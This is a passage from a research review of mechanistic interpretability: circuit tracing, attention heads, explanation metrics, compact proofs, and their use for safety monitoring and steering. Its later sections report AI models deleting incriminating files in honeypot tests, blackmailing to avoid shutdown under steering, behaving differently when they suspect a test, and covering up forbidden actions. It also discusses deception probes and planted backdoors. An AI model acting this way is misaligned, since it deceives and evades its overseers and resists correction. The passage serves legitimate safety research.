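They also had to find out which heads carry each edge of the graph. In the original method, an edge may span many layers, and the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance. They avoided this by putting sparse autoencoder features on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. However, effects through the MLP layers are then no longer linear, as they were with transcoders, and attributions through those layers may be hard to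 interpret or may hold only for one prompt.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, QK attribution recovered both missing steps:

- At the first "Sally", heads look back to "Aunt" because a "first name" query feature matches a key feature for titles that precede names. They copy across the information that this is an aunt's name.
- At the second "Aunt", other heads look for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. They find "Sally" and copy it.

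To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the calculation of where certain heads attend. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunts' names. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, apparently because later heads compensated for the ones they had disabled. When they froze the other heads' attention, they needed fewer than half as many. Their account ignores position, which would matter if the text mentioned two aunts.

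For the multiple-choice question, the researchers found "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. A small group of heads tends to attend to such features in any context, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing these features on B and adding them to A or C changed Haiku's answer. But the researchers could trace how Haiku knows that 1945 is correct only as far as features for the end of World War II, in the question and at "1945". Error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens, so the explanation of the attention pattern still relied on an unexplained step, how Haiku recognizes the correct answer.

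Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that it recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question, as one would expect. The features that led to the two answers received similar inputs from "banana", but through different attention heads. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the calculation of where these heads attend was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18+5=23, again without any clear sign that the model calculates the answer first.

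A researcher who had made the obvious guess, that the frozen attention performed recall followed by comparison, would probably have been wrong. This is a strong reason to open a black box even when its likely contents seem clear. But the evidence comes from a few chosen prompts in one model, and QK attribution has an important gap. Positions compete for a head's attention, so a full explanation has to cover why the head did not attend to other positions. The method computes scores for those positions too, but researchers have to search them by hand. It also doesn't obviously help with the scrambled request, where the tracing ended in error nodes.

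### What the same heads do on other text

An account based on a few prompts may not hold for other text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool for viewing a head's behaviour across a large and varied set of texts, and used it to revisit the head that had picked out the right option. The examples on which the head was most active included sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. In each case, the head seemed to attend to whatever the model had marked as relevant and copy it. Selecting the correct answer was only a small part of its role. Luger and colleagues think the head has a single general function, but they could not describe it precisely enough to test on every example, so there is no specification that could replace the head in an explanation.

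Another head seemed much easier to specify. Earlier work had found that it helps count the width of a line of text, but it also links the parts of long words and the two tokens of a year (the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776"). The attention patterns and QK attributions were consistent with a simple rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The rule is wrong for only 13 of the 1,000 years, so a random sample of 100 years would miss all 13 about 27% of the time. But those years are probably common in modern text, so in practice the rule would fail more than 1.3% of the time.

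A third head tends to attend to items that don't belong. The researchers wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities were in one country when one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. The head's weights fit this behaviour, because they turn a positive similarity between a country and its own cities into a negative one.

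The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. In one passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that word, so the Ivory Coast was again the odd one out. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08, as expected. But with the names of 51 other African countries, the median weight was only 0.27, although they were all just as out of place in the passage. Luger and colleagues say they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

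### Results outside Anthropic

Several groups have rebuilt circuit tracing for open models. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report, in a joint review by researchers at five organisations, that these replications generally produced sensible graphs and that users of the website Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 graphs. Cross-layer transcoders usually performed better than per-layer ones, though not dramatically. The review also found that graphs often contain too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important circuits.

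One experiment in the review shows that reproducing a model's output more closely doesn't necessarily explain more of it. The researchers gave transcoders for GPT-2 extra training to match the original model's predictions. The divergence between the original predictions and those made with the transcoders fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also dropped slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

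In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the company Goodfire tested the method on a task with a known mechanism. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that certain MLP neurons compare years, promoting later ones and suppressing earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, which achieved a token accuracy of 59%.

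Goodfire found features that are active before larger numbers, but the results were less clean overall than the original ones. The most influential feature for one answer mainly promoted years above 60, largely regardless of the starting year. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active in phrases such as "pros and cons". Goodfire chose all the features from a single prompt, so using more prompts might give a cleaner result.

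The narrow features may also come from the transcoder rather than GPT-2. Lindsey and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs for addition show separate lookup features for combinations of digits. This is a problem for black-boxing because a transcoder that splits a general rule into many special cases makes the component look like memorisation.

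Groups outside Anthropic have also worked on attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with many sparse heads, and combined it with transcoders to trace induction through a two-layer model. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that the research group OpenMOSS has since added such heads to attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs list the pairs of features that determine where each head attends. Luger and colleagues caution that computing where these replacement heads attend can still involve many independent interactions at once, and that researchers have little experience interpreting such objects.

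Researchers can also change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that removes most attention connections. Across ten graphs, accounting for 90% of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in ordinary GPT-2. However, the simpler explanation applies to the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

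None of this removes the error nodes. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B that left 27% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained, averaged over the model's 36 layers. When every layer could use the same number of features, the unexplained share was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Allowing more features in the difficult layers reduced the unexplained share there by less than two percentage points. These middle layers are among those where the DeepMind team expected to find most of the computation that matters for alignment.

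## Measuring what an unexplained component costs

The completeness and replacement scores from circuit tracing measure how much of one graph depends on error nodes. Each graph covers a single prompt, so the scores don't show how much of a model's overall behavior a black-boxed component leaves unexplained. The simplest broader measure is how much worse the model predicts text when researchers swap the component for their description of it.

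### Loss recovered

*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, gives the standard formula:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the original model's average loss when predicting the next token. H₀ is the loss after zeroing the component's output, and H* is the loss with the replacement in the component's place. A score of 1 means the replacement does as well as the original component, and 0 means it does no better than zeroing the output.

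Suppose the original loss is 3.0, zeroing the component raises it to 8.0, and the replacement gives 3.2. Then

loss recovered = (3.2 − 8.0) / (3.0 − 8.0) = 0.96

A score of about 96% in this example still means an extra loss of 0.2, which raises perplexity by about 22%. When Merullo and colleagues deleted weights from OLMo-2 7B, perplexity rose by 20% and the model lost almost all its ability to recite memorised passages. That edit would also have scored about 96% with the baseline used here.

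The score also depends on how badly the model does without the component. The same replacement would score 98% if zeroing the component raised the loss to 13.0, but only 50% if zeroing raised it to 3.4.

Rare behaviour has almost no effect on loss recovered. Suppose a replacement omits a fact that matters for one token in a million, and the probability of the correct token there falls from 0.9 to 0.0001. The loss on that token rises by about 9.1, but the average loss rises by 0.0000091, and loss recovered falls by less than 0.0002 percentage points. Nanda and colleagues proposed this measure to check whether they had found all the facts that the early MLP layers add, but a missing fact of this kind would barely change it. *SAEBench* treats good scores for sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient.

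### Understanding as a shorter proof

Tests on sample inputs can miss failures. If a model is small, researchers can instead run it on every possible input, and the record of those runs is a proof of its accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed using the length of such proofs to measure understanding. Researchers who treat the model as a black box have to try every input, but those who know how it works should be able to write a shorter proof.

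Each proof shows that a model's average accuracy is at least some number b. It begins with a mathematical argument that a certain computation on the weights of any model with this architecture never returns more than the model's true accuracy. The rest is a record of running that computation on the model in question, with b as the result. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the record. A mistaken explanation can make b uselessly low, but the model's accuracy will still be at least b.

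Wherever the explanation leaves something out, Gross and colleagues use whichever possible value does the most damage, a method they call pessimal ablation. Ordinary ablation might use zero or an average instead.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The main experiments used 151 models trained from different random seeds, with K = 4 and numbers from 0 to 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The paper compares 102 proof strategies that rely on different amounts of understanding of the model.

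The head's QK part gives larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and its OV part copies the number the head attends to. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6. But such a number is the right answer only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences, so this unreliability barely affects the average accuracy.

### Counting the cases

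A smaller vocabulary makes it easier to see what the explanation saves. With ten digits and four positions, a brute-force proof has to check all 10⁴ = 10,000 sequences.

The next strategy relies on an attention head's output being a weighted average of what it reads. Suppose the model finds the maximum when it appears with copies of just one smaller digit, and this holds for each smaller digit in the sequence. Then the model also finds the maximum when those digits appear together. The proof therefore needs to cover only sequences with a largest digit m, a last digit, and copies of at most one other smaller digit. Order has little effect on these models, so the proof assumes the worst order instead of checking each one.

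- If the last digit is m, the other three positions hold up to three copies of a smaller digit, which gives 1 + 3m cases.
- If the last digit is one of the m smaller digits, the other positions hold at least one m and up to two copies of a smaller digit, which gives m(1 + 2m) cases.

Each m therefore has 1 + 4m + 2m² cases, and adding these up from m = 0 to 9 gives 760. For sequences of 20 digits, the same reasoning gives 6,040 cases instead of 10²⁰. For the actual models, with 64 numbers and four positions, it gives 178,816 instead of 16,777,216.

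Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Sub-cubic proofs also use what the researchers learned about the head, such as the fact that the last number hardly affects where it attends. The table gives averages over the 151 models:

| Proof strategy | Accuracy guaranteed | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
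| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with a cheaper bound on attention scores | 31.6% | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because shorter proofs rely on more pessimistic assumptions about whatever they do not check.

The last column comes closest to measuring how much black boxes leave unexplained. It shows how many numbers researchers would still have to fill in by observation if everything in the explanation were correct. If the whole model is one black box, they need 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ numbers, about a billion. If they divide the model into its separate paths, they need three tables of 64 × 64 numbers and two of 64 × 4, or 12,800 numbers. They still don't know why any table contains the numbers it does. Most of the reduction comes from knowing how the parts fit together,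 which is encouraging for the proposal to leave many small submodules unexplained. But these models have only one layer, so their parts fit together in an unusually simple way.

The cubic proof also works for longer sequences. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%.

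A guarantee of 95.3% leaves almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences uncertified. Unlike loss recovered, the proof shows which ones, because it works through the inputs group by group. Researchers can check whether the uncertified groups include any cases they care about.

### Small errors that add up

The weakest guarantees come mainly from errors with no pattern that researchers can exploit. In these models, the attention scores come from a product of four matrices. The strongest pattern in the product, which gives larger numbers higher scores, is about 620 times as strong as the next. After Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, the remainder looked like noise.

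In the model they studied most closely, this noise changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the noise is nearly harmless. But finding the figure of 1.85 means multiplying out the matrices, which the shortest proofs are meant to avoid. Cheaper methods have to allow for the errors in the four matrices combining in the worst way:

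| Method | Largest possible error | Equivalent change in the number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out part of the product | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply together the most each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 | 6 |
| Combine the largest differences within rows, one matrix at a time, in time linear in the number of parameters | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

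The last bound is about six times the difference in score between 0 and 63, so it guarantees nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

The same obstacle faces any explanation with many black boxes, unless researchers know how the small errors in each one interact.

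The bounds still contain information about an explanation's quality. Among proofs of the same length, those for models with a more dominant attention pattern tended to give better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, however researchers arrived at it.

The same approach can help decide between rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied small networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier studies had described different algorithms for this task, and earlier tests had not ruled out either one, but neither explanation gave a useful bound. A more complete explanation by Wu and colleagues led to a proof that ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy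 for 45% of their models. The speed-up is modest, and the result for the other 55% is weaker.

### Opening the MLP layer in modular addition

The models that Gross and colleagues studied had no MLP layers, the components researchers most often leave unexplained. A model that does modular addition provides a test case with an MLP layer. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so with a modulus of 59, 40 + 30 gives 11.

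Earlier studies had explained nearly everything else in small transformers trained on this task. In one type of model, each number a becomes a point on a circle at the angle ka, for a handful of frequencies k. Attention averages the points for a and b, which gives a point along the line at angle k(a + b)/2. The MLP layer doubles the angle to k(a + b). The output step then gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to

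|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))

The second factor is largest when c is the right answer. Researchers call this the "pizza" algorithm. They had run the MLP layer on every pair of numbers, of which there are only 59² = 3,481, and confirmed that it doubles the angle. The layer was therefore a black box whose specification they had tested on every possible input.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the layer does this. Each of its 512 neurons works mainly at one frequency. A neuron has one phase, φᵢ, in what it responds to and another in what it writes, and the second is almost exactly double the first. Apart from a common factor, the neurons at frequency k together contribute

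Σᵢ wᵢ · ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)] · cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and wᵢ is a weight. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so this sum works like the rectangles that students draw to estimate the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, with width wᵢ. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral with an exact answer:

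∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The layer doubles the angle because its neurons carry out this integration approximately.

This explanation lets us bound the layer's error without running the layer on any pair of numbers. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so each rectangle's width and position limit its error. Yip and colleagues add up these limits once, and the total bounds the layer's error for every a, b and c. Evaluating the layer on all pairs takes on the order of 3,481 × 512 × 128 ≈ 228 million multiplications, where 128 is the size of the residual stream. A method that is linear in the number of parameters takes on the order of 65,536 + 3,481 ≈ 69,000 steps.

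For the model's four frequencies, the guaranteed upper bound on relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, where a bound below 1 is informative. The actual error was 0.03 to 0.05. The bound is at least ten times too large because it adds up the gaps and overlaps between rectangles without letting them cancel, much as in the attention example. Yip and colleagues say they don't fully understand how the network arranges its rectangles.

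The result was checked on 151 models trained from different seeds. In 100 of these, every neuron wrote at the same frequency it read. Across the 358 combinations of model and frequency in those 100 models, 82% had approximation errors that were all below 0.1. The median bound on the integration error in that group was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive method. The explanation therefore seems to describe a common solution, but not every trained model.

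Opening the layer also resolved a discrepancy. The pizza formula predicts weak scores when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because its first factor is then close to zero. The model's real scores fit a formula without that factor better, with an R² of 0.98 instead of 0.86. Researchers could see this mismatch from the outputs alone, but they needed the neurons to explain it. Most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

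−cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c))

When the pizza factor is near zero, cos(k(a − b)) is near −1, so this term favours the correct answer exactly where the main mechanism is weak. "Doubles the angle" correctly described what the layer mainly does but left out this correction.

A layer that stores facts may offer no such shortcut. If the early layers in Pythia memorise which sport each athlete plays, a proof has to check the athletes one by one. This takes little compute for a list of known names, so by this measure, little is lost by treating the lookup as a black box unless the guarantee also has to cover every other name.

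### Explanations as compressed descriptions

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) proposes a more general way to score explanations. It describes a model as a diagram of connected components, together with the function each component computes. An explanation assigns a human-readable description to each component, and these descriptions must combine into a correct account of the whole model.

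They borrow their score from the minimum description length principle, which favours the explanation that takes the fewest bits to state:

L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour | explanation)

The first term on the right measures the explanation's complexity. The second measures its faithfulness as the number of bits needed to correct the explanation to match the model. Gauderis and colleagues recommend setting a minimum standard of faithfulness, then looking for the simplest explanation that meets it.

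They apply the standard to individual components, so someone should be able to reconstruct each explained component from its description, to within a chosen tolerance. This rules out empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which is true of every component.

The framework allows partial explanations, which leave some components undescribed. But the standard then covers only the explained components, so an explanation could score well by leaving out everything difficult. A fair comparison would also have to count the length of a description of the missing components, which in the worst case is a list of their weights. For the five MLP layers in the athlete study, that list would take up roughly 500 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, compared with less than 300 bytes for the table of athletes and their sports.

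Both figures are defensible, because Gauderis and colleagues let researchers measure faithfulness on only the inputs they care about. The table is enough if the explanation only has to predict one of three sports for those athletes. If it has to reproduce everything the layers do, researchers currently have nothing much shorter than the weights. A score for an explanation with black boxes therefore means little without the range of inputs and outputs it covers.

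The framework also gives a rule for when to open a black box. Suppose a component takes 1,000 bits to describe. Splitting it into two parts of 300 bits each, with 100 bits for the connections, reduces the total to 700. If each part took 480 bits, the total would rise to 1,060 and the split wouldn't be worth making. A split that shortens the description is worthwhile only if the benefit isn't outweighed by the new parts being harder for people to understand.

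Gauderis and colleagues argue that, with a suitable way of counting bits, the absence of a successful compression indicates that a component has no simpler interpretation. This holds only if no such compression exists, which is hard to establish. The MLP layer for modular addition went unexplained for almost two years after the first detailed account of the task, until researchers found a compact description of it. A failed search is therefore weaker evidence than the theory requires, particularly if researchers have tried only a few kinds of description.

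### Guarantees for language models

Compact proofs have been hard to extend because researchers had to write a new one by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct activations at many layers. The proof follows the reconstruction error through the model:

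error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from the layer

K is the most the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 10, an error of 0.01 could grow to 100 after four layers, even without new errors.

The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The method gave informative bounds within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model, so it is still far from a proof about even a very small complete language model. Loss recovered also fell with depth, from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. Part of the error comes from several features acting on the same neuron at once, and training the crosscoder to reduce this overlap helped. With that training, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the second layer preserved 63% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with 10% for an ordinary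 crosscoder.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) aim for a narrower guarantee on GPT-2. They ask how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can differ from the part of the model it replaces when someone rewords a sentence. For each word, they take the region spanned by its synonyms' vectors. Verification software then bounds the difference at one layer over a region of possible activations.

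Their tests show why good average scores on ordinary text are not enough. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and measured the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after, from 0 (none shared) to 1 (all shared). At the worst layer of GPT-2, the overlap was 0.27 for sparse autoencoders and 0.70 for transcoders. In one example, a sentence about cultivating a pathogen activated features for that meaning of "culture", but a slightly reworded version activated features for workplace culture. Someone who screened requests by reading the features would have let the reworded version through.

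Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed after 21% of the one-word substitutions. But the certified errors were also large, especially in later layers. Loose bounds can't fully explain this, because deliberate attacks also found increasingly large errors there. Retraining the layer 6 sparse autoencoder to take the verifier's bounds into account reduced the certified error by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could prove robustness to rewording for only two or three of the top 20 features.

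These guarantees apply to one layer at a time, as do those for crosscoders. The image-model guarantees of Hadad and colleagues cover a whole circuit, but only with the rest of the network held at fixed values, so they are of little use for predicting how an active black box would affect the circuit. Ladner and Althoff would have to show that every activation one block can produce lies within the region they certified for the next block before they could combine their layer guarantees into one for all of GPT-2. At layer 6, the regions they used were about five times too small for this.

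## Which alignment tasks partial understanding can serve

Nobody can guarantee that an explanation of a whole language model is complete, but many safety tasks don't need that guarantee. A monitor that flags requests for help with hacking is useful if it is right often enough, even if nobody knows how the model recognises those requests. Certifying that a model never deceives its users requires far more understanding, because deception could come from any component researchers left unexplained.

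### Reading a variable

The least demanding task is to read a variable as one component passes it to another. Researchers need to know which activations carry the variable and whether the reading stays accurate on new inputs. They can treat the computation that produced the variable as a black box.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest kind of probe gives a prompt of n tokens the score

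score = (1/n) · Σⱼ w·xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at token j in a middle layer and w is a learned list of weights. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can intervene instead of answering. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds very little cost. The best probes did about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to classify the requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

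Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging scores across all tokens dilutes a short harmful passage. If 20 tokens score 5 each and the rest score 0, the average is 1 in a 100-token prompt but 0.01 in a 10,000-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues got better results by scoring each run of ten consecutive tokens and taking the highest score. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. But jailbreaks and conversations with many turns remain difficult, and the new techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence.

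*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that scores every token as the model generates it, so that a system can interrupt a harmful answer partway. The probe uses a small recurrent network, which is more flexible than a linear readout. Sutter and colleagues warned about such flexibility, but it matters less for a monitor, which only has to classify new text correctly. The paper still lists accuracy, locating the harm within the text, and running costs as obstacles to wider use.

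Deception is harder to monitor than hacking. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. The probes' accuracy was no better than chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% for those with more than 7 billion, and above 90% for versions trained to reason. Even 90% would be too low for many uses. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive and the probe correctly classifies 90% of both deceptive and honest responses, it flags about 100 honest responses for every deceptive one it catches.

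A probe also detects only what it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a more open-ended tool. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a text description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

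This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, although they became more informative in the quantitative tests as training went on. The tool is a pair of language models that nobody has fully explained, so researchers are using one black box to interpret another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods.

A simpler readout, the Jacobian lens, applies a single matrix at each layer to show which concepts the model represents there. Researchers compute the matrix by averaging, over many token positions, how small changes at that layer affect later activations. Some positions add a lot of noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced this noise by grouping similar activations and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readouts. The improved lens more reliably showed the intermediate steps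 of a model's reasoning.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose individual MLP neurons by looking at what activates them and what they add to the output, without training a readout. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Monitors of this kind are becoming more important because models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also describes the effectiveness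 and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

### Changing a variable

To change a model's behaviour, researchers have to find a direction that later layers use, and they must be able to change it without disrupting too much else. They don't need to explain how the model computes the variable that the direction represents.

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which describes a test using 100 "honeypot" scenarios. These give a model an opportunity to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took the opportunity, but in over 80% of its responses it said that the scenario looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

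The researchers tried to suppress this awareness. They took the model's activations on the last token of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those for "The following is a real scenario". They then subtracted a multiple of the resulting vector v from the residual stream at every token:

v = h(fictional) − h(real)

x′ = x − c·v

Here h is the activation on each sentence and c sets the strength. They made four vectors from pairs of prompts and took ten more from sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention testing less often. The effect on its actions varied:

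| Test | Mentioned testing, unmodified | Misaligned actions, unmodified | Misaligned actions, most effective vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, most vectors produced misaligned actions 1% to 5% of the time or had no effect. Ten random features of the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so the increase did not come simply from disturbing the model.

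*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reads too much into one number when it describes the result as revealing a misalignment rate of roughly 8%. That rate is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers tuned the steering strength to make the effects as large as possible while keeping the output coherent. With 100 prompts, an observed rate of 8% is also compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%. That range includes the 11% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, so the experiment can't show which model behaves better when it doesn't suspect a test.

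In one case, the steered model deleted incriminating files without first writing out the reasoning that usually precedes such an action. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have impaired the model's reasoning. In a separate set of 50 longer, simulated interactions, steering mostly made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions, and the model did not start pursuing harmful aims of its own.

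In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda concludes that subtracting the difference between two prompts worked here, while the search for near-complete understanding contributed nothing. Unlike the ordinary test, the method could show whether awareness of testing affects the model's actions, but it did not show why. The model might behave well because it expects someone to be watching, or because the thought of a test reminds it of its ethical principles. The first explanation is much more worrying, and the two differ in the part of the computation that nobody explained.

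Steering can also fail because researchers choose the wrong direction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), for example, describes two features that both seem to represent "green". Suppressing one of them changes the model's answer about the colour of grass from "green" to "red". Suppressing the other doesn't affect that answer, but it changes the model's answer about the numerical code for green on a web page.

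The two features looked alike because the usual descriptions cover only the text that activates a feature and the words it directly promotes. The researchers assembled ten groups of three to five lookalike features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it also saw which later features each feature connects to. The second score is still poor, but the improvement suggests that steering requires some understanding of what happens downstream.

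The same problem came up in a safety test of Claude Haiku 4.5, where researchers amplified several "desperation" features and only one made the model resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The others seem to concern talking about desperation. A monitor or steering vector built on one of those would have missed the behaviour despite its convincing label.

Newer models still show evaluation awareness. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

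### Finding the cause of a known problem

Sometimes researchers know that a model has misbehaved but not why. Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a serious security flaw in important monitoring code. The model may be confused or it may be sabotaging the code, and the right response depends on which. Researchers have to explain the path from the cause to the behaviour without knowing at the start which components it runs through. But they have an actual case, so they can test a suspected cause by removing it and running the case again.

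Nanda reports that sparse autoencoders are good for finding possible causes that nobody had thought of, while simple probes and steering vectors work better once researchers know which concept they are looking for.

In the Sonnet 4.5 study, researchers compared snapshots from different stages of training to find out why the model's scores had improved. Four of the features that had become more active on the misalignment tests seemed related to recognising a test. Steering experiments then showed that suppressing these features could change the model's behaviour.

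In a third check, the researchers tested whether the features also matter when nobody interferes with them. They ran each honeypot prompt ten times on an earlier snapshot, for 1,000 responses in total. Among responses that did not mention testing, the features predicted misalignment better than chance, but only weakly. The features are therefore a contributing cause of misalignment, but they account for only a small part of the variation.

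Some of their evidence did not come from inside the model. They exaggerated the difference between two versions of it by changing the scores for the next token:

amplified scores = new + α · (new − old)

The method adds α times the difference between the new and old models to the new model, so α = 0 gives the new model, α = −1 gives the old one, and α = 1 doubles the difference. The amplified model mentioned testing more often and earlier in its responses. This method treats both models entirely as black boxes, yet it pointed to the same change as the features did.

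Researchers can measure how well such tools work by planting a problem in a model and asking investigators to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents audit a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents that could read activations as text did better than those using baseline methods, and they could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They tried this on models with planted backdoors, among other problems, and it helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Such a comparison makes partial understanding much more practical, since investigators can focus on what changed and treat most of the network as a black box.

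But planted problems are probably easier to find than natural ones, because fine-tuning makes a limited change to a model whose earlier version is still available. If a problem developed gradually throughout training, there may be no clean version for comparison. And in a real investigation, nobody can tell the investigators whether they have found the whole cause.

Lindsey says that Claude and other AI systems have already carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Developers have to explain such incidents to the public, so they have to show what led to the behaviour, even if they have a vector that prevents it.

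### Redirecting a goal

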